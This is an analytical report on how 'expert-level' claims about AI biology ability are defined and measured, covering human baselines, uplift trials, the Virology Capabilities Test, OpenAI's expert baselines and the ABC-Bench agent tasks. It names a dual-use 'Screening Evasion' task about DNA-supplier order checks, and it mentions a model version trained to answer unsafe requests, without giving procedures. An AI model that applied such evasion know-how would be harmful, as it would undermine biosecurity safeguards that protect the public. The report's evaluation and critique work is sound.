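# What "expert-level" means in claims and risk thresholds for AI in biology

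## Four things "expert-level" can mean

AI developers, lawmakers and official bodies use "expert-level" to describe AI models whose ability in biology is comparable to a trained specialist's. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The phrase matters because much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that what helps a researcher develop a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon. A developer that decides its model has reached expert level may have to add safeguards or hold back a release, and a California law on advanced AI models includes the phrase "expert-level assistance".

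"Expert-level" does not specify which expert. A virologist with a recent doctorate and one of the few people who have spent decades studying a single family of viruses are both experts, and a model may outscore one but not the other. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological ability, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write that the term "allows much room for interpretation" and could include expertise with little relevance to the threat in question.

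### Benchmarks, baselines, uplift and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. A biology benchmark may consist of multiple-choice questions about why an experiment failed, or of longer assignments that a model completes with software tools. A raw score means little without human scores on the same test. A score of 60 percent, for example, is impressive if professors score 30 percent but poor if students score 90 percent.

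Researchers therefore collect a human baseline, the score that people get on the test under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the model. Testers can then report the model's percentile, the share of those people that it outperforms.

Developers do not always compare their models' scores with those of experts. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When they added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken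 a harder version of a virology test than the model had.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than a similar person can do without it. Researchers usually measure it in a trial where some participants have the model and others have only older tools such as internet search. Much of the worry about biological weapons concerns uplift to novices, people with basic technical training but no specialist experience, although each developer defines "novice" differently.

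A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's frontier safety framework, its published safety policy, calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, collects the biological thresholds of six companies and finds that they share a core criterion, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Crossing the threshold does not prove that anyone could carry out an attack, because an attacker would also need a laboratory and materials. The Forum treats the threshold mainly as a trigger for further risk assessment or safeguards, and wants developers to base the decision on several kinds of evidence.

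The common threshold concerns uplift to novices, but a benchmark with an expert baseline ranks the model against experts. Using that ranking to judge whether a model meets the threshold requires a further argument.

### Four comparison points

A comparison point is the person, group or arrangement against which testers judge a model's ability. "Expert-level" can refer to any of four.

The least demanding standard is usually the median credentialed expert, the middle performer among people with a stated qualification, most often a relevant PhD. The model and the expert each work alone, and a model that wins has outscored at least half of the sample. Testers can also require a higher percentile. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that a leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities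 Test. In Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. Anyone applying the scheme still has to decide who counts as a skilled adult in a field such as virology.

A much harder test compares the model with a top specialist, one of the best few people in the world at the specific task. A claim that a model matches or beats such a person is difficult to support, because the best person in a sample is rarely the best person alive. Burnell and colleagues make the general point that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. They also note that the uncertainty around a maximum score is difficult to quantify, which is one reason to be wary of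 claims that a model is "better than every expert we tested".

"Expert-level" can also mean that the model alone performs as well as a team of specialists who pool their knowledge. In the strongest version, the team has no time limit. Testers sometimes approximate this with a consensus baseline, which uses the answers a group agreed on instead of individual scores. Most expert baselines are weaker. In the comparison by Zhang et al., experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. Those scores don't show how well the same experts would have done as a team with more time.

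The remaining comparison point is the assisted expert, who does the task with the model as a tool. Testers compare an expert who has the model with the same expert, or the same kind of expert, working without it. This measures how the model changes what experts can do, whereas comparisons with a median expert, a top specialist or a team rank the model against people working without it.

### An invented example

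In a made-up example, ten experts each answer the same 20 questions alone and score 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 and 13. Their median is 5.5. A team of experts without a time limit scores 16. The model alone scores 10, and an expert from the middle of the group scores 12 when using it.

| Comparison | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model against the median expert | 10 and 5.5 | Model ahead by 4.5 |
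| Model against the best expert tested | 10 and 13 | Model behind by 3 |
| Model against the team | 10 and 16 | Model behind by 6 |
| Median expert with the model against the median expert without it | 12 and 5.5 | Expert gains 6.5 |

The model beats nine of the ten experts, so a developer could accurately say that it outperforms 90 percent of them. A critic could also accurately say that it loses to the best expert and falls well short of a team. These results would put the model below a framework's threshold if that threshold were the ability of a leading specialist. If the threshold were a large gain for trained biologists, the same results would be a strong reason for more safeguards, since the typical expert's score more than doubles.

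The ranking is also sensitive to which experts take the test. If the expert who scored 13 had not taken part, the same model score would have been higher than every expert's.

The ranking doesn't determine the gain either. If the assisted expert had scored 9 instead of 12, the model would still have helped by 3.5 questions, but the expert would have done better to hand in the model's answers unread. This happens in practice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, which they call augmentation. They found no synergy on average, which would mean the pair did better than either alone. The pair did worse than the better of the two by about 0.23 standard deviations.

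In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. In another, people classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If that carries over to biology, a top specialist and a median expert could get quite different results from the same model.

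These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's models, and their design may have held participants back. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Results with such feedback tended to be better, especially when the AI also explained its advice. This evidence is correlational because none of the studies experimentally varied feedback, but it does suggest that an expert's performance on the first day with a model is a poor guide to their performance after months of use.

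### What a complete claim states

Besides the comparison point, a complete claim states the population of experts, the task, the time the experts had, the tools each side could use, the year of the comparison, and how testers counted the model's repeated attempts.

The first thing to specify is the population, because every percentile depends on it. To measure general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues propose comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A model at the 99th percentile of that group could still be worse at virology than an ordinary virologist. For tests of chemical and biological ability, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and fields, and how the testers recruited them. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating AI benchmarks, includes a criterion on whether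 the human score comes from an average or an expert group.

"Biology" is too broad a description of the task. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with LLMs outscored experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (0.413 to 0.310 on a scale from 0 to 1) but scored lower than experts on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (0.253 to 0.325). The answer format also matters. Reed and colleagues point to a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 59 percent when it had to pick one correct answer and 44 percent when it had to find all the correct ones, though the questions also differed slightly between the two versions. o3 led its predecessor, o1, by nine points on the harder format but was level with it on the easier one, so only the harder format showed progress.

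Time and motivation affect people more than they affect software. An expert is easier for a model to beat if they have ten minutes for a question that would normally take a day of reading, or if they have no reason to try hard. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly run baseline can be artificially low and lead readers to overstate the risk from a model. They ask evaluators to report the time limit, the resources available to participants and, ideally, the incentives and the time participants actually spent.

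Tools complicate the model's side of the comparison too. Developers increasingly sell systems in which a model can search the web, run code or call other models. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system because that is what people will use, but they concede that the ability testers attribute to a model then depends on the software around it. If a model with a search engine beats an expert without one, the result reflects the search engine as well as the model.

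The year matters because both the models and the baselines they are compared with change. A ranking holds for only one version of a model. An uplift study has to establish what people can do without the model, which depends on the other tools they have. As of May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI measured help to novices against the tools of 2021 and Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, while other companies used whatever was currently available. A baseline that rises as ordinary tools improve could hide a dangerous growth in absolute ability. Fixing the year prevents this, but the baseline becomes less realistic over time. Unassisted groups are also now hard to arrange. Zhang and colleagues had to keep their internet-only participants away from the AI summaries in Google's search results.

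Repeated attempts can change a result even when the model stays the same, because LLMs give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Suppose that the model's 10 in the invented example was the average of five runs, which scored 7, 8, 10, 11 and 14. If the testers report the best run, the model beats the top specialist, who sat the test once. McCaslin and colleagues expect both the mean and the maximum to be informative in most cases, the mean because it describes typical behavior and the maximum because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. Still, a user benefits from the best of five answers only if the user, or some other check, can identify it, which is hard for a novice.

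### Doing the expert's task and giving the expert's help

In any of these senses, "expert-level" can mean that a model performs a task as an expert would, or that it gives a novice the help that an expert would give. The abilities overlap, but the novice has to ask for help, and a good helper also has to find out what the novice has misunderstood, explain the next step in words the novice can follow, and catch mistakes the novice does not know how to report.

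Both senses appear in the Frontier Model Forum's brief. Its list of warning signs includes a model that carries out "expert-level scientific reasoning", which refers to the model's own performance. The brief also reproduces Amazon's threshold, where "expert-level, interactive instruction" refers to the help a model gives someone who is not a subject-matter expert.

A model's performance on its own is weak evidence of how much it helps people. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.492 for LLMs working alone and 0.253 for novices who could consult LLMs. The novices failed to extract much of the models' knowledge or did not trust it. Physical work adds another gap between a model's test scores and its usefulness to novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial with novices in a real laboratory,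 concludes that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much the models of that period helped with lab work.

Uplift trials come closer to measuring help, but they seldom test whether that help is literally expert-level. Testing this would require comparing novices who use the model with novices who can consult a human expert. The comparison group in Zhang and colleagues' study had the internet instead. Their results therefore show how much the models helped novices, but not whether a virologist would have helped them more.

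## The Virology Capabilities Test: individual virologists

The finding that a leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a pandemic prevention organization, published the test with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. The VCT compares models with individual virologists on practical laboratory problems. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

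*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and found that the VCT was one of the three most common public benchmarks. Ho and Berg consider it more informative about real risk than the other two because it targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers pick up more from colleagues and experience than from textbooks.

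### How SecureBio wrote the questions

SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at an annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, according to its article *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. They needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had just under six years on average. Together, 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, so writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. AI Frontiers' commentary on the test, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), gives the number of contributing virologists as 57, and neither article explains the difference.

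The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and some closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology it judged too hazardous. SecureBio points out that researchers use all these techniques every day for beneficial work, so the test does not measure hazard directly.

Testers can ask the same questions in several formats. SecureBio recommends the one it used for the human baseline. In that format, each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Ho and Berg note that this format is harder for models than choosing a single answer or writing a free response.

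### How the virologists took the test

For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions in the areas they had named as their specialties. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test.

SecureBio argues that the baseline is fair mainly because it tested people on methods they count among their top competencies, rather than on any part of virology. Two other conditions support that claim. The virologists could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the test on the Effective Altruism Forum. They also had no part in writing or reviewing the questions they answered, according to AI Frontiers, so nobody had the advantage of having seen the answers.

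SecureBio's article does not state how many virologists took the test, how long they had or whether they could use AI tools. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, two tests that SecureBio modeled on the VCT had a time limit and a ban on LLMs, so the VCT may have had similar conditions. Even if AI tools were allowed, they probably did little to raise the human scores, since all the participants whom SecureBio asked said they did not use LLMs in their work.

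The baseline is also less realistic because the human scores come from individuals, who would normally have colleagues to ask. A virologist writing for SecureBio recalls that during their PhD it was normal to take a failed experiment to several colleagues, each with years of practice in a particular technique. The article presents the VCT as a simulation of that experience, which reasonably describes the model's part in the test, since it takes the role of the colleague.

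### What an average of 22.1 percent means

The scoring rule partly explains why virologists missed almost four in five questions in their own specialties. If every question listed five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 74 percent of the time, independently, the expert would get all five right only about 22 percent of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). A model that judged each statement correctly 85 percent of the time would score about 44 percent, double the expert's score, although its accuracy on single statements is only 11 points higher. Real questions are less uniform, and mistakes within one question are probably related, but the example shows how all-or-nothing scoring can turn a moderate difference in knowledge into a large difference in score.

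SecureBio also selected questions for difficulty. Many came from niche problems that contributors had encountered in their own experiments, and the screening removed questions whose answers non-experts could find online. A virologist could work in the relevant specialty for years without encountering a problem that another laboratory had.

Disagreement among experts probably lowers the average further, because the answer to each question is what a few virologists agreed on, and a virologist who would defend a different answer gets no credit. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus and that leading models were surprisingly good at it. It attributes the models' performance to their training data, which contains advice from a great many specialists across papers, patents and online forums. In its view, the models in effect give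 those specialists' collective answer.

If this is right, some of the models' advantage comes from predicting what virologists agree on, which is useful only to the extent that the consensus is correct. The consensus is probably a good guide for routine laboratory problems, but this is less certain for the hardest questions. Ho and Berg describe some problems as so specialized that they approach the limits of expert consensus, and SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. The 22.1 percent average does not separate answers that were wrong for lack of knowledge from answers that reflected a defensible minority view. Testers could estimate how common each was by showing the virologists the key afterward and counting the answers they still disputed.

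### The claim about 94 percent of virologists

The two averages compare o3's score on all 322 questions with the scores of virologists who each answered only some of them. SecureBio calculated the 94 percent figure differently, by comparing each virologist with o3 on that person's own set of questions.

In a hypothetical example, one virologist scores 30 percent on a hard set of questions where o3 scores 40, and another scores 45 percent on an easier set where o3 scores 60. o3 outperforms both, even though the second virologist's 45 percent is higher than o3's average for the whole test. Comparing scores on the same questions is fairer than comparing every expert with that average, because experts are not helped or hurt by how hard their set is.

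A ranking does not show the size of the lead, though. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent on the test and outperformed 81 percent of the virologists, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 percent and outperformed 75 percent. o3 scored only about 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but ranked 19 percentile points higher, because many of the virologists had similar scores. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out.

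The published ranks also suggest how large the group was. AI Frontiers reports 53 percent for GPT-4o, 67 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89 for o1. It puts o3 at 95, one point above SecureBio's figure. If each number is the share of virologists that the model outscored, the smallest group that could produce 53, 67, 75, 81, 89 and 94 percent after rounding has 36 members. In a group of that size, o3 would have outscored 34 people, and outscoring one more or one fewer would have moved its rank by almost three points. This is an inference from rounded percentages, and a larger group would also fit.

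Individual scores depend partly on luck because the question sets are short. On a set of 20 questions, a virologist whose true accuracy is 22 percent would often score nine percentage points higher or lower by chance. The few who beat o3 may have been better than it or just lucky, and the same uncertainty applies to those who scored slightly below it.

The 94 percent figure ranks o3 among the virologists SecureBio recruited, who each worked alone. They were not a random sample, and SecureBio does not claim to have found the leading specialist for each method. A sentence such as "o3 is better than 94 percent of virologists" leaves out both the sample and the task.

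### A normalized score

Justen (2025), in a study of eight biology benchmarks, uses a normalized score that puts results from different tests on a common scale:

normalized score = (model − expert) / (1 − expert)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A result of 0 means the model matches the average expert, 1 means it has a perfect score, and a negative number means it scored below the average expert. For o3 on the VCT, the result is (0.438 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221), or about 0.28, so o3 covered about 28 percent of the distance from the average expert's score to a perfect score.

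That sounds less impressive than saying o3 scored twice as high as the experts, which is also accurate. The choice of measure can change which test appears to show the larger lead. AI Frontiers reports that o1 scored about 87 percent on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, against 60 percent for human experts. As a ratio, this lead is smaller than o3's on the VCT (1.45 times the expert score instead of 1.98). On the normalized scale it is much larger, at about 0.68, because an expert score of 60 percent leaves less room for improvement.

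The normalized score has weaknesses of its own on the VCT. It combines a model's result on the full test with an expert average from selected sets. It also assumes a perfect score is possible, which is false if the answer key contains errors.

### Scores since 2025

Later models have moved further ahead of the same baseline. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Among the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. Once a model outperforms the whole sample, its rank cannot rise, so further improvement is visible only in the raw score.

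Anthropic reports VCT results in its system cards, the documents it publishes when it releases a model. According to its system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574, up from 0.483 for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows these results with some earlier and later ones. The normalized scores are calculated from the published figures using the baseline of 0.221.

| Model | Reported | Score | Normalized score | Source |
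|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.438 | 0.28 | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0.483 | 0.34 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 0.520 | 0.38 | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.574 | 0.45 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.59 | 0.47 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.58 | 0.46 | Anthropic |

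Small differences in this table mean little. Before testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated its version of the test to support newer models' settings for how long they reason. With the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so their order reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

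Developers also choose which version of a model to report. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training, including one without the usual safeguards, and published the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the model's maximum capability, but the result is not directly comparable with a score from a single version. Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, slightly below Opus 4.7's 0.50. Anthropic has since released another model, and the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* does not include the VCT.

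### From "average score achieved by expert baseliners" to "expert"

Anthropic treats a VCT result as notable if the model "meets or exceeds the average score achieved by expert baseliners (0.221)". This wording makes clear that the figure is an average of scores from individuals who took the test. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic repeats the definition but shortens it to "the expert baseline of 0.221" when reporting the result. Someone who reads only the result won't learn that the number is an average of individual scores. Both wordings omit that the virologists answered questions in their own specialties and that they had to find every correct statement.

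The titles of the early articles are even shorter. SecureBio's includes "expert-level virology assistance", the forum announcement's includes "expert level at many virology skills", and AI Frontiers' includes "Expert-Level Virology Skills". All three articles explain that the experts answered questions in their own fields, but people often repeat a title without the article. Official reports have since repeated the result.

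The short form can lead to mistakes. According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 described the VCT as saturated, meaning so easy that it no longer distinguishes between strong models, because the model had exceeded the expert baseline. They think this was an error. A test is saturated when models approach the highest achievable score, and the average virologist scores far below that on the VCT. The best score at the time was 43.8 percent, and it's implausible that more than half of the questions had faulty answers. Later models have scored close to 60 percent, which supports Ho and Berg's view.

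The baseline is limited as a warning sign because models passed it long ago. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above the 0.221 baseline, and every model in the table scores about twice the baseline or more. A mark that all recent models exceed cannot help a developer decide which of them needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic does not rely on it alone. For Mythos 5, it describes its automated tests as one indicator among several and gives more weight to expert assessments and the model's general ability.

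AI Frontiers warns of the opposite mistake, that companies will set the bar too high. If a developer is concerned only when a model far exceeds human virologists, a real virologist, who has the skills to cause serious harm, would count as "not concerning enough". This is a good argument against waiting for superhuman scores, but a weaker one for treating a model with a virologist's score as being as dangerous as a virologist, because the virologist can also do the laboratory work, which the test does not measure.

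### What the test supports and what it leaves untested

The VCT supports a comparison with the median credentialed expert if "credentialed" is defined fairly loosely. SecureBio required question writers to have one year of graduate-level research experience, which is less than a PhD, and its article gives no separate requirement for test takers. The evidence for that group is strong, because several models from different companies have outscored the typical virologist on questions in the virologist's own specialty, and their lead grew from 2024 to 2026.

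The evidence about help for novices is less direct. SecureBio argues that a student can now describe a failed experiment to a model and get guidance comparable to a senior colleague's. It accepts as partly true that a person needs expertise to ask such detailed questions, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where the VCT's questions begin. That is plausible, but in the VCT a virologist describes the problem clearly, and a beginner may not notice which detail matters. Ho and Berg think the VCT's difficulty makes it more credible that models could substantially help novices, but they remain skeptical of inferring this from tests in this format. They consider a low score on such a benchmark good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous.

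The test does not compare models with top specialists, even when a model beats everyone in the sample. SecureBio has another test, World Class Bio, with 96 questions about knowledge that it believes only a handful of leading experts have. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent, and SecureBio reports that the model outperformed every expert who took that test except one, who had answered only two questions. Questions about rare knowledge make a test harder, but comparing a model with the world's best experts would still require them to take it and answer enough questions to produce meaningful scores.

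The VCT also does not measure what an expert can do with a model's help. SecureBio asked some participants whether an LLM that matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But these participants did not yet use LLMs at work, and SecureBio did not have anyone retake the questions with a model's help.

The test also lacks a comparison with a team, although its answer key loosely resembles one. A few virologists agreed on each answer, so a model's score is the share of questions on which it fully matches a small group of experts. Claude Mythos Preview did so on 57 percent. The group would score 100 percent by definition, but that doesn't show how well it would do on questions it had not written or reviewed. Testers would need a consensus baseline on new questions to measure that.

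## Groups of experts and time limits: OpenAI's baselines and ABC-Bench

The Virology Capabilities Test ranks models against virologists who worked alone. OpenAI also compares its models with groups of experts. The baselines in its system cards from February 2025 to September 2026 include averages, medians, 80th percentiles and consensus scores. Some tests have two of these baselines, and a model can pass only one of them.

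OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four tests for the company's High threshold, which concerns help to novices. For each test, OpenAI uses human experts' scores to set an indicative threshold, above which a result counts as a warning sign. One of the tests is the VCT. The other three also cover practical laboratory problems, but OpenAI used different experts and summarized their scores in different ways.

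### Three tests and the people who took them

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions. Each describes a published laboratory procedure that contains a serious mistake, gives the disappointing result, and asks how to fix the procedure. The research organization FutureHouse wrote them as multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI removed the answer options to make the questions harder and more realistic. For the baseline, OpenAI tested 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

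OpenAI built a second test with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, consisting of 60 four-option multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The answers are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure or does not know people in the field. OpenAI does not state how many experts took this test.

TroubleshootingBench first appeared in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 in 2025. Scientists with relevant PhDs wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several of its steps. They wrote three questions about each procedure, 156 in total, and other experts reviewed the questions. The procedures are not available online, so a model cannot look up the answers. Twelve other PhD experts took the test to provide the baseline.

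The table shows the human comparisons and Astra's results. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Experts | Comparison in 2025 | Comparison in 2026 | Astra, raw | Astra, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 36 | Average, 40% (one correct answer); "median", 22.1% (all correct answers) | 80th percentile, 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | Median, 42%; consensus, 54% | 80th percentile, 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
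| Tacit knowledge | Not stated | 80th percentile, 63%; consensus, 80% | Consensus, 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 80th percentile, 36.4% | 80th percentile, 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

An 80th percentile is still a comparison with individuals. It separates roughly the top fifth of the sample from the rest, so in a small sample it depends on only a few people. With 12 experts, it is close to the third-highest score, and replacing one strong participant could move it by several points.

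In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the virologists' score of 22.1 percent a median, although SecureBio reports it as an average. By July 2026, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had corrected this to a mean and switched its threshold to 31 percent, an estimate of the 80th percentile among SecureBio's 36 virologists. The switch made little practical difference because GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, scored 55.5 percent, above both figures.

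In its *deep research system card*, published in February 2025, OpenAI compared models with an "expert baseline" of 38.4 percent on BioLP-Bench, a published test, but didn't specify whether that figure was an average, a median or something else.

### One model between two baselines

The clearest split result is in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* from April 2025. One version of o3 scored above the median expert (42 percent) on ProtocolQA Open-Ended but below the expert consensus (54 percent), two baselines about 13 questions apart on a 108-question test. OpenAI could accurately have said that this version performed better than a typical PhD scientist or that it performed worse than PhD scientists as a group.

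That version of o3 could browse the web, and OpenAI had trained it to answer even unsafe requests. No other model in the comparison reached the median. OpenAI warned that online discussion of the original questions might have helped models. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI blocked a list of websites during the test and checked for cheating. Every model then scored below the median, including those that could browse. Some of o3's lead over the median scientist may therefore have come from what it found online. OpenAI does not say whether the scientists could use the web.

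More than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5 percent, again between the two marks. By then, OpenAI was describing the 54 percent as the 80th percentile of the 19 scientists instead of their consensus. The entries in the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards do not explain the change. The 80th percentile and the consensus could both be 54 percent, or one of the labels could be wrong. If 54 percent is the 80th percentile, a model that scores 55 percent has beaten most of the scientists individually. Beating their consensus would be a stronger result, because the model would have beaten their combined answers.

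OpenAI also dropped the 42 percent median from those two entries. Someone who reads only the Astra card will learn that Astra scored 41.4 percent and missed the threshold of 54, but not that this score was less than one point below the median scientist's, or that the adjusted score of 45.4 percent was above it.

### How a consensus score can exceed individual scores

OpenAI describes the consensus on the tacit-knowledge test as "treating the most common expert response to each question as correct". Taken literally, this would give the experts a score of 100 percent. The published score of 80 percent makes sense only if OpenAI took the most common response as the group's answer and marked it against a separate answer key.

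A vote like this usually scores higher than the typical voter because people make different mistakes. If 11 experts answer independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right on every question, a majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. With four options the group can do better still, because the wrong votes may split three ways, letting the right answer win with less than half the votes.

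Voting does not remove mistakes that experts share. Suppose each expert has a 70 percent chance of being right on 80 percent of the questions, but only a 20 percent chance on the rest, because most experts believe the same wrong answer. The average expert scores 60 percent. A very large group scores 80 percent by voting, because it gets all the questions in the first set right and all the others wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show how a group's consensus could score 80 percent when few of its members come close.

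OpenAI calculates its consensus from individual answers, and its definition does not require the experts to have met. This matters most for knowledge that few people have. If five experts each know the answer to 40 percent of the questions, independently of one another, and three have to agree, the group is right only 32 percent of the time, which is worse than one expert alone. But for 92 percent of the questions, at least one of the five knows the answer. If they could talk, and the person who knew could always convince the others, the group would score 92 percent. Real teams would score lower because confident people are sometimes wrong, but unlike a vote, a discussion would give the person who knows a chance to persuade the others.

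The tacit-knowledge test contains questions that OpenAI chose because few people can answer them, so a consensus score could be far below what a team would achieve. On an open-ended test, someone also has to decide which free-text answers count as the same before finding the most common one. OpenAI does not explain in its ProtocolQA entries how it did this.

### Astra and the consensus of 80 percent

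Whether Astra beats the consensus on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how testers score refusals. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dual-use requests, and Astra refused more of these questions than earlier models did. Its raw score of 63.3 percent is well below the consensus and almost the same as the 80th-percentile expert score from 2025. With refusals counted as correct, its score is 90 percent. On the other three tests, counting refusals as correct doesn't change whether Astra beats the expert baseline.

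OpenAI calls the adjusted figure a conservative upper bound because it counts every refusal as a correct answer. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. To match the consensus, Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 refused questions right. It got 86 percent of the questions it answered right, so it probably could have done this unless the refused questions were much harder.

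Refusals also make models from different years difficult to compare. The deep research system scored up to 72 percent on this test in February 2025, higher than Astra's raw score 18 months later, but this does not show that OpenAI's models became worse at biology. OpenAI attributes some of the large jumps in its adjusted scores mostly to safety training, which produced more refusals, rather than to better biological ability.

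Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests, if its adjusted score on the tacit-knowledge test counts, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI suspects two of those three, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, are saturated and is considering retiring them. The evidence that TroubleshootingBench is saturated is thin. OpenAI first raised the possibility when GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, and it thought the difference might be noise. Astra's raw score is still below 50 percent, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

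### Biologists who can program

Most of these tests consist of questions that an expert could answer in a few sentences. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with biologists on longer assignments. The models work as agents, meaning they can run code and use specialist software, and they can also search the web during two of the three tasks. One task is to design DNA fragments to a specification, and another is to write a program for a laboratory robot. The third, Screening Evasion, is a dual-use design task about the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Software scores the submissions against fixed criteria.

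For the baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited people with a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Participants also needed at least one year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming experience. They had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They were not allowed to use AI, and the researchers enforced this with screenshots taken through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and by comparing submissions with answers from AI models.

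Altogether the experts spent 175 hours on the tasks. The table gives their mean scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Experts scored | Mean expert score | Model results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 ± 0.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | Weakest task for the models; three refused every attempt |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores |

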